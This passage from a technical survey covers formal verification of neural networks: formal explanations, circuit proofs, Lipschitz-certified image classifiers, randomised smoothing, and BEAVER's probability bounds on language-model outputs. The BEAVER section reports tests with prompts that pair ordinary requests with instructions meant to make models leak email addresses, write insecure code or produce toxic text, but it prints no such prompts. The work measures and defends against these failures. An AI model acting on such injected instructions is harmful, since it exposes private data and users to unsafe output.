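The method needs fairly tight bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues applied it to ResNet-2B, a small residual network from the verification competition that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. It has about 110,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. With ε at 2/255, a single round freed only 5.5 of an image's 1,024 pixels on average. The explainer then computed tighter bounds by allowing only a limited number of further pixels to change at once, and repeated this after each group it freed. That raised the average to 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network.

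The paper also reports that the complete procedure, which includes a final check of the remaining pixels one by one, frees 241 pixels on average. That is about half the earlier average, even though the final check can only free more pixels. The lower figure covers "the full dataset", so the two averages may come from different images, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The explanations therefore contain either 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels on average.

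### The largest network with a formal explanation

The largest network for which anyone appears to have published a formal explanation is CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs. It is more than 150 times as large as ResNet-2B and an eighth the size of VGG16. De Palma and colleagues used it three months before Boumazouza and colleagues described FAME as the first method to scale to large networks while making explanations smaller.

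There are other differences besides size. The developers of CNN-7 trained it to be provably robust, so its bounds are tighter than those of an ordinary network. De Palma and colleagues then chose values of ε larger than those used in training, and a robust network is more likely to have a non-empty explanation at these larger values.

At this scale, the standard algorithm gives a misleading result. If the verifier times out before determining whether a pixel matters, the algorithm keeps the pixel to be safe. On CNN-7, with a limit of 60 seconds per call, the algorithm ran for four hours on each digit and produced explanations averaging 452 pixels. It kept every one of those pixels because the verifier had timed out, so none was shown to be necessary.

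De Palma and colleagues' explainer, FaVeX, reports undecided pixels separately and lets them keep moving in later queries. An attack then has more pixels to work with, so it is more likely to find a counterexample when the next pixel becomes free. The explainer also starts each attack from the end point of the last one and changes only the new pixel. In branch and bound, it can reuse the cases from the previous call. These are the averages for CNN-7, each from only three images:

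| Images and method | Features in the explanation | Counterexample found | Undecided | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard definition | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4 hours |
| Digits, undecided pixels left free | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 minutes |
| Photographs, standard definition | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| Photographs, undecided pixels left free | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The new method adds information about which pixels can change the answer in combination with the others. The guarantee is no stronger than before, since it still requires the undecided pixels to stay fixed, and the explanations are slightly larger.

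### Circuits inside a network

The same search works on a network's inner parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, such as a neuron or a convolutional filter, as long as the remaining circuit still reproduces the network's output. To check this with an ordinary verifier, the paper joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier must prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a small region.

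Most methods for finding circuits test only sampled inputs. The researchers ran the same search once with sampling and once with proofs, on 100 batches of inputs per dataset:

| Dataset | Circuit size with sampling | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Circuit size with proofs | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 neurons | 19% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 filters | 47% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
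| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 28% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 10% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second in every case, but most of the circuits it found stopped matching the network somewhere in the small region around the inputs. Adding one to three components on average was enough to get a circuit that provably matched throughout that region. This is a good result for formal methods, because the guarantee makes the explanation only slightly larger. However, the networks are vision models of the kind used in verification research, while much of the interest in circuits concerns language models.

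Removing components is also less straightforward than freeing input features. The paper illustrates this with a toy network that combines its parts by exclusive or, where two equal values cancel out. Suppose the network outputs x₂ and a circuit has three parts, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing either copy breaks it, but removing both leaves x₂, which is correct. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at three parts, although one is enough.

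The researchers prove that this can't happen under a stricter test, where the circuit must match the network for all values the removed components could take over a range of inputs, not just for a fixed value such as zero. The proof requires that the range include all the inputs being tested, and that every mixture of component values from different inputs count as possible. Certifying only the second kind of robustness took 90 minutes per circuit on the photographs.

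### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The circuits above are the result of a proof search. With compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, a person instead works out how a network operates first, then uses that knowledge to shorten a proof about it. Their proofs give a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs, a much broader claim than robustness around one image.

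One experiment used small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, and a brute-force proof runs the network on every one.

Knowing the mechanism makes most of that work unnecessary. The attention layer gives most of its weight to the largest number, and the network copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore group sequences by, for example, their largest, next-largest and last numbers, then bound the effect of everything else. That leaves at most 64³ groups, about 262,000. A more detailed account of how the attention scores arise can shorten the proof further.

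Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds on the networks' accuracy. The main obstacle was that parts of the weights had no recognisable structure. A short proof has to assume the worst-case error from each of these parts, and these errors add up even though they would mostly cancel out when the network runs.

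In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a finite group, such as the reorderings of five objects. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Like the transformers, these networks do a single mathematical task with a known right answer for every input. There is no mathematical definition of the right answer for a photograph classifier, and nobody has an explanation of how one works that is complete enough to replace brute force.

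### Are the explanations too large to read?

An explanation that lists 452 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit is hard to use, and De Palma and colleagues describe one such explanation as too coarse to provide meaningful insight. They therefore highlight the pixels for which the explainer found a counterexample. In their example, these pixels cover a small part of the image and suggest a way to turn the digit into another one.

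That example is more favourable than the averages, which are 207 highlighted pixels for digits and 467 highlighted features for photographs. These are too many to take in as a list, although a person may be able to see a shape in them.

Formal explanations are large partly because verifiers are weak, and they should shrink as verifiers improve. On ResNet-2B, tighter bounds alone removed about 470 pixels from the average explanation. Some of the remaining size may reflect how the network actually works. If a classifier's answer depends on hundreds of scattered pixels, no short explanation can guarantee that answer, and any method that produces one is wrong. The low scores of Anchors and SIS suggest that such wrong explanations are common.

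Pixels make poor features for explanations, and better verifiers won't change that. People explain a stop sign by its shape, colour and lettering. An explainer could use these as features instead, but someone would first have to define mathematically which changes to the lettering, for example, are permitted. Formal explanations are easier to read when the inputs are already meaningful, such as the distances and speeds in an aircraft controller.

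### Bugs in explainers

A formal guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published a study of PyXAI, a public explainer for decision trees and related models. They found that PyXAI gave incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they tested. Marques-Silva cites the study in his 2026 paper and argues that formal guarantees matter only if people can check explainers for bugs.

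The four researchers work on competing explainers, but that doesn't weaken the finding much, because anyone can check it. A single input that agrees with an explanation but gets a different class proves the explanation wrong, and anyone can run that input through the model.

The study doesn't cover neural networks, where errors may be harder to find. Neural networks are much harder to reason about than tree models, and an explainer for them also inherits any bugs in its verifier, whose proofs nobody routinely checks.

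One safeguard is to certify the explainer itself, and Marques-Silva mentions early work on this. The standard algorithm allows a simpler one. The search may take hundreds of verifier calls, but the guarantee depends only on the last successful call, which covers all the features that end up free, so a user can repeat that single query with a different verifier. To check that no feature is superfluous, the user needs one counterexample for each feature in the explanation and can confirm each with a single forward pass. This second check isn't possible for CNN-7 under the standard definition, because the explainer found no counterexamples.

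## Experiments with image models built or wrapped to be certifiable

The tools described so far try to prove properties of a finished network. A developer can also plan for the proof, either by building a classifier whose sensitivity has a known limit or by wrapping an existing classifier in a procedure that provides such a limit. Both methods have produced certificates for classifiers with hundreds of millions of parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each certificate is a radius around one image within which the classifier's answer stays the same. Distances in this section are Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

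### From a sensitivity limit to a radius

A network is L-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most L, so that moving the input by a distance d moves its list of scores by at most L × d. Suppose "stop sign" has the highest score and leads the runner-up by m. The shortest move that erases this lead lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2. By Pythagoras, that moves the list of scores by m/√2, so the input must move by at least m/(L√2):

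certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With scores of 3.1 and 2.4 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. Once L is known, computing the radius takes one forward pass.

A large lead gives little robustness if L is also large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary residual network has a lead of 10.2, but an alteration of size 0.07 eliminates it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34.

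The usual way to find L for a deep network is to multiply the limits of its layers, and for ordinary networks the product is far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, but together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true value is 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports limits between about 52,500 and 195,600 for versions of ResNet18, a fairly small ImageNet classifier. Even at the lower figure, a lead of 10 gives a radius of 0.00013, which is too small to cover a change of one brightness step out of 255 in a single pixel value. A useful certificate therefore requires a network designed and trained to have a small, accurate limit.

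### The first ImageNet certificates of this kind

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to do this at ImageNet scale. The obstacle was the shortcut in residual networks, which adds a block's input x to its output g(x). If g can amplify a change in its input by at most a factor of K, the standard limit for the sum is 1 + K. The sum reaches that limit only when the changes in x and g(x) point in the same direction, which is unlikely with thousands of dimensions. The paper's network, LiResNet, makes g a plain convolution and applies the non-linear step afterwards, so the shortcut and convolution merge into one linear operation whose limit a program can estimate directly.

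They also changed the training objective to push an image away from all rival classes at once, whereas earlier objectives pushed it away only from the closest one. On a dataset with 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images early in training, so each pass could undo the previous pass's progress.

LiResNet classified 45.6% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly and had certificates of radius 36/255 (about 0.14) for 35.0%. Running the certification procedure on all 50,000 photographs took less than a minute.

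These certificates depend on the estimate of each layer's limit. LiResNet uses the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a limit that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally checked a certifier from the same family as LiResNet and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the certifier reported that a digit classifier was robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

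### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters, up to about 14 times as many as VGG16. Every weight matrix in LipNeXt's main layers is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it. The limit for each matrix is therefore exactly 1, and so is the product of these limits, however many layers there are.

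Training tends to destroy this property, because adding small corrections to the entries of a rotation matrix leaves a matrix that is not a rotation. Many earlier networks restored it with a conversion formula inside each layer, which slowed training. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a very small rotation. Computing that rotation exactly requires an infinite sum, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, but when the training steps are small, the first few terms are enough. For a rotation of 0.01 radians, the first three terms stretch lengths by only about one part in a billion. To stop these errors from building up, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

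The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which image models normally do with convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of the image's internal representation) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and may change its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts. Each block rotates the channels into a new mixture, moves a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions, and rotates them back. It then applies another rotation and takes the absolute value of most channels, which can't increase the distance between two inputs. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

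The table compares LipNeXt with its predecessors on ImageNet. BRONet, from 2025, builds orthogonal convolutions with Fourier transforms. The researchers trained a separate network for each radius, so there are two figures for ordinary accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary / certified accuracy, radius 36/255 | Ordinary / certified accuracy, radius 1 | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
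| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported | 10.5 |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% | 17.8 |

(The 2023 paper gives LiResNet 86 million parameters for the same accuracy at the smaller radius.)

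At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt gains 8.2 points of certified accuracy over LiResNet. At the smaller radius, it gains 3.6 points over BRONet, but only half a point over the BRONet trained with extra AI-generated images, which LipNeXt didn't use on ImageNet. Half a point is a small gain for a model with 23 times as many parameters, although ordinary accuracy also rose by 4.7 points. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times as wide, and so about 16 times as large, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. That is less than two points per doubling in size, but accuracy was still rising at a billion parameters.

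Training is quick for networks of this size. The times in the table are for a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, so one pass with the largest network takes about 2.4 card-hours. The billion-parameter LipNeXt takes less time per pass than BRONet, which is less than a tenth of its size, because BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at high precision. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues point out that this makes its certificates depend on rounding throughout the pipeline.

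None of these networks uses attention. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by one another, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs, much as the slope of x² grows with x, and so it has no Lipschitz limit. Researchers have designed versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

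Randomised smoothing works with any architecture because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the certificate formula that later work uses.

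Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of the image "stop sign". Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, so that the noisy copies centre on a different point. The proof has to establish how far the probability of "stop sign" could fall for any classifier that starts with the same p.

Before the shift, the worst classifier can be wrong on only a share 1 − p of the noisy images. It does the most damage by being wrong on the images that the shift makes more common by the largest factor, which are those furthest along in the direction of the shift. Its decision boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to that direction, and only the distance to the boundary matters.

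Gaussian noise stays on the near side of the wall with probability p, which places the wall σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. "Stop sign" keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the image all the way to the wall, so:

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share gives 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

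LipNeXt builds a Lipschitz limit into its layers, and smoothing also imposes one by averaging over noise. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base classifier.

The exact value of p is unknown and has to be estimated from a finite number of votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to compute a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. By their formula, the largest certifiable radius is 1.5σ with 100 unanimous votes, 3.2σ with 10,000, and 3.8σ with 100,000. One ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card.

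*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts certification time nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network. The resulting certificate is as strong as one based on sampling only if the method also accounts for the approximation's error.

### How large the wrapped models have been

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided retraining by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and ran it for one step on each noisy copy of the image. Other researchers had already trained both models, which have 857 million parameters in total.

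Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) achieved the best result since then in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They kept the same denoiser but fine-tuned a smaller classifier on the images where the denoiser's mistakes were most misleading.

| System | Parameters (denoiser + classifier) | Test images | Certified at radius 0.5 | At radius 1 | At radius 3 |
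|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | about 26 million (classifier only) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 552 + 305 million | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 552 + 87 million | 100 | 74% | 64% | 29% |

With 100 test images, the 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine points, so the lead could be chance. Fine-tuning still seems to help. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' own comparison at that radius, it was 62% for an unmodified classifier, 68% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images, and 74% with their method.

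The wrapped image classifiers don't appear to have grown since 2022. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still uses the classifier that Carlini and colleagues chose. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so it would also hold for a larger one. The limit is computation, because each certificate takes thousands of runs.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend smoothing to models that answer questions about an image in words. The answers rarely match exactly, so a second model, called an oracle, sorts them into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless" before the vote. The researchers also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples would preserve most of the certified radius. The method adds noise only to the image, not to the question.

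They prove that the oracle's mistakes don't invalidate the certificate as long as its error rate is below one half. But the proof assumes that the oracle mislabels harmful answers as harmless exactly as often as the reverse. Suppose it labels 10% of harmful answers harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If it labels 85% of all answers harmless, only about 83% are, so the certified radius is slightly too large. The certificate still holds for the oracle's labels, which may differ from a person's.

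*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter against simultaneous changes to the image and the text. It shows that separate certificates for the two can't simply be combined, because changing both can flip the filter's decision even when each change is within its own certified limit.

### How small the certified changes are

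A radius of 1 allows a change of the full 255 brightness steps in one pixel value, eight steps in each of 1,000 values, or about two-thirds of a step in each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph. LipNeXt's smaller radius of 36/255 allows a single-step change in at most 1,296 values, fewer than 1% of the total.

The stop-sign specification at the start allowed every value to move by one step. Covering that specification for a full-size photograph takes a radius of 1.52, which is larger than either radius reported for LipNeXt on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of their photographs at 1.5, just short of that radius. But brightening the whole photograph by ten steps, which a passing cloud could do, is a change of size 15.

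Smaller images are easier to certify. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by one step each is a change of size 0.22. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, certified 68.6% of these photographs against changes of size up to 0.28. For those photographs, the guarantee is deterministic and covers the whole stop-sign specification.

Certificates from smoothing are statistical, so some may be false. At 99.9% confidence, certifying 50,000 images could produce as many as 50 false certificates on average. More samples can make false certificates rarer, but can't rule them out. The classifier's prediction is also a vote over a sample of noisy copies, and it declines to answer when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' classifier declined for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies of each, and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it decline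 more often by choosing changes to the image that nearly split the vote.

Both kinds of certificate guarantee that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can get a large certified radius for the wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images are labeled, but a car on the road has no labels to check against.

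### Is this verification of the models people use?

Neither route shows whether the networks people already use are safe, which is what they want to know. LipNeXt is a new network that leaves out convolutions and attention and gets 57% of ImageNet photographs right, while the classifier that Carlini and colleagues wrapped gets 88.6% right on its own. Smoothing can wrap a classifier in real use, but the guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies of an image, not to a single run of the classifier without noise.

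The objection is correct about what these experiments prove. A smoothed system with 857 million parameters isn't evidence that verifiers can analyse networks of that size, because smoothing doesn't analyse the network. LipNeXt's certificates do depend on its weights, but only on the fact that the matrices are orthogonal. They avoid the case-splitting that limits α,β-CROWN, and they don't show how α,β-CROWN would perform on an ordinary network with two billion parameters.

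Defenders of the approach can reply that other engineers have also made proofs practical by designing systems with proof in mind. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof from 2009, kept it below 10,000 lines of C and simplified its design to make the proof manageable. The programming language Rust goes further by having its compiler reject any code outside specially marked sections whose memory safety it can't establish, including some code that is safe. Programmers accept that restriction because they can usually rewrite the program to do the same job.

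How well the comparison holds depends on how much the restriction lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of photographs correctly, against 97.9% for an unrestricted classifier that Carlini and colleagues used. Some developers would accept that loss in exchange for a guarantee, but few would accept the gap on ImageNet, which is more than 30 points.

The loss may not be permanent. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite evidence that, on many standard datasets, a classifier could in principle be both perfectly accurate and robust at the usual radii. Brau and colleagues report a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The ordinary accuracy on ImageNet of networks certified at 36/255 rose from 45.6% to 57.0% in three years. However, more data may bring only slow progress. Brau and colleagues cite an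 experiment on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

The comparison with seL4 is weaker for the property being proved. seL4's proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, which is what its users rely on. These certificates cover only small pixel changes, but users of a road-sign classifier need it to recognise signs in rain or behind a branch. A better design can make the existing property easier to prove, but it cannot extend that property to cover such conditions.

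## Experiments with language models

The certificates for image classifiers cover small changes in pixel values, and text has no obvious equivalent. A proof can let a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, vary by up to ε. But almost no point in that region corresponds to a word, and a real synonym may lie outside it. A verifier can instead use the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and its chosen synonyms. The box includes all of those substitutions, but the proof must also hold for the many points in it that aren't words.

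The output is a bigger obstacle. A classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, usually picks one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that existing verifiers can't handle this combination of chance and repetition. It is more useful to ask how likely an answer is to obey a rule.

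Someone also has to write the rule, but there is no agreed definition of a harmful answer. Researchers therefore use an oracle to classify answers, as in the smoothing of vision-language models. The oracle can be a neural network or a simple search for forbidden strings, and the guarantee again covers only its classifications.

### Proofs that use the weights

Attention is hard to bound partly because of softmax and partly because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose two such numbers, q and k, each lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses linear bounds needs a flat surface that never falls below the product q × k. Two surfaces fit tightly, q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, but the first surface gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, but the first gives exactly −1 and the second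 gives 3.

An earlier verifier always used the first surface. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two surfaces and tune the mixture separately for each product. They write the lower of the two with a ReLU, so they can tune the mixture the same way α-CROWN tunes slopes.

The experiments tested the method on ten transformers that classify sentences or reviews as positive or negative, with 140 problems for each. The largest standard model has six layers of width 512 and about 9.4 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. The experiments also used TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with about 14.5 million parameters, two-thirds of them in its embedding table. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by up to ε and every other word stays fixed.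 On the six-layer models, the new method could prove this for values of ε up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could.

Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, allow a different kind of proof. Suppose one number in the memory starts at zero, and at each token it is multiplied by 0.9 and then changes by at most 0.1. It can be at most 0.1 from zero after one token and 0.19 after two, and it can never get further than 1. The interval from -1 to 1 therefore covers texts of every length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use such intervals to certify small classifiers of film reviews. For one design, which classified 83.7% of reviews correctly, they proved for 72.2% of reviews that the label stays the same when any combination of words is replaced with listed synonyms, however many copies of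 a given text come before the review.

That is an unusually broad guarantee, but the networks have only two layers of width 64. They also retain no detectable trace of a review once about 4,000 neutral words follow it. When Xie and Alanwar allowed the preceding text to be any sequence built from eight different tokens, they couldn't certify any review.

A language model with 145 million parameters seems to be the largest transformer with a property proved from its weights over a whole set of inputs, though larger ones may exist. The property is a Lipschitz bound, which Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced throughout training in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Attention has such a bound if its input vectors can't exceed a fixed size.

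One version has a sensitivity limit below 10 and predicts the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, while an ordinary model of this kind reaches 39.4%. To match that, the researchers had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. Under the certified-radius formula for image classifiers, a lead of 10 would then give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. This limit is proven for a 145-million-parameter transformer, but it has no practical use. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a low limit inherently conflicts with accuracy, because attention often has to pick out one token sharply, which such a limit prevents.

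### Searching the possible answers

BEAVER treats the model as a source of probabilities, so it does not have to bound attention. Given one prompt and one oracle that checks a rule, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's answer obeys the rule. Wadhwa and colleagues first released it in December 2025 and had revised it by November 2026.

The program keeps a tree of partial answers, each with its probability. At each step it picks the most probable unsettled answer. If the answer is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is finished, the oracle checks whether it obeys the rule. The lower limit is the total probability of the answers that obey the rule, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the answers that break it. The gap between the limits is the total probability of the unsettled answers.

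Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "list", "delete" and a marker that ends the answer, and the rule forbids "delete". The first token is "list" with probability 0.7, "delete" with probability 0.2 and the end marker with probability 0.1. After "list", the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, in the same order.

| Step | Forward passes so far | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
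| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run the model on the prompt; "delete" (0.2) breaks the rule | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Run it on "list"; "list delete" (0.07) breaks the rule | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Judge the finished answer "list" (0.56) | 2 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Judge the empty answer (0.1) | 2 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Only answers that begin "list list" remain, with a total probability of 0.07. If the next-token probabilities stay the same after "list list", a third pass narrows the limits to 0.716 and 0.723. The example uses a shortcut by rejecting an unfinished answer as soon as it contains "delete". This works only for rules whose violations can't be undone by later tokens.

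The search stops when no unsettled answer is more probable than a tolerance set by the user. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that expands one partial answer per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than this search. Another such program might still reach a verdict in fewer passes, since a verdict may not need every probable answer.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built an earlier tool called LLMChecker. It keeps only the few most likely tokens at each step and groups the rest together. It then passes the resulting tree to a standard model checker, a program that computes the probability of reaching a given state. For Google's model Gemma, three tokens cover 90% of the probability on average. But if each step keeps 90%, only 35% is left after ten tokens. The results are exact for the truncated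 process, which can differ a lot from the model.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. In the privacy task, an answer counted as a violation if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of company mail. In the coding task, pattern-matching rules checked for insecure C or C++ code. In the toxicity task, a neural classifier called Detoxify classified each answer as toxic or not. Answers were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

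They call a prompt "risky" if the upper limit on the probability of obeying the rule is below 90%, "safe" if the lower limit is at least 90%, and "open" otherwise. The first two columns of figures give the average limits, and the rest count prompts as risky / safe / open.

| Model | Privacy limits | Toxicity limits | Privacy verdicts | Code verdicts | Toxicity verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
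| Qwen3-4B | 51.3–51.7% | 68.4–90.8% | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.7–53.6% | 3.1–31.7% | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.0–51.3% | 0.4–39.4% | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.6–48.6% | 56.6–78.6% | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.0–52.3% | 2.2–23.7% | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

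The limits are very tight for email addresses, where a model has few plausible answers, and loose for open-ended text. Model size hardly matters. The 70-billion-parameter model needed the fewest passes on the privacy task, about 15 per prompt.

The label "safe" is generous here, because the model may still break the rule in up to one answer in ten. The oracles are also debatable. Under the privacy rule, producing a listed address counts as a leak whether the model memorised the address or guessed it from the pattern in the prompt's five examples.

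The computing needs are modest. On average, a privacy prompt took 19 forward passes and 3.5 seconds, a coding prompt 1,139 passes and 133 seconds, and a toxicity prompt 538 passes and 123 seconds. The prompts ran 32 at a time on one H100 graphics card, or two for the largest model, so a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes.

Tighter limits quickly require many more passes. On the coding task with Qwen3-4B, a tolerance of 0.01 took 219 passes per prompt and left a gap of 39 points. Lowering it to 0.0001 took 6,126 passes and left a gap of 15 points, with a third of the prompts unresolved. On toxicity, fifty times as many passes narrowed the gap only from 27 points to 18.

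Answer length is the main reason. If a model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of about 3%, well above the tolerance, and a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³. BEAVER could still show that such a model often breaks a rule early in its answers, but it would leave nearly all complete answers unsettled, so it could hardly ever certify a prompt as safe.

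The same thing happens even with short refusals, because a model can phrase one in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning ended with a decision to refuse a toxic request in 301 samples, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of them.

They found a more worrying mismatch on the coding task. For 49% of the samples in which the code drafted during reasoning passed the oracle, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky. But in the cases they inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line, so the model hadn't switched from secure to insecure code.

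BEAVER's verdicts can also support claims about a set of prompts. The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample from a larger collection, so standard statistics give a range for the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for every model. The collections contain only 4,096 to 10,000 prompts, so checking every prompt instead of estimating from a sample would take between one and six hours per model at the measured speeds.

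### What sampling can guarantee

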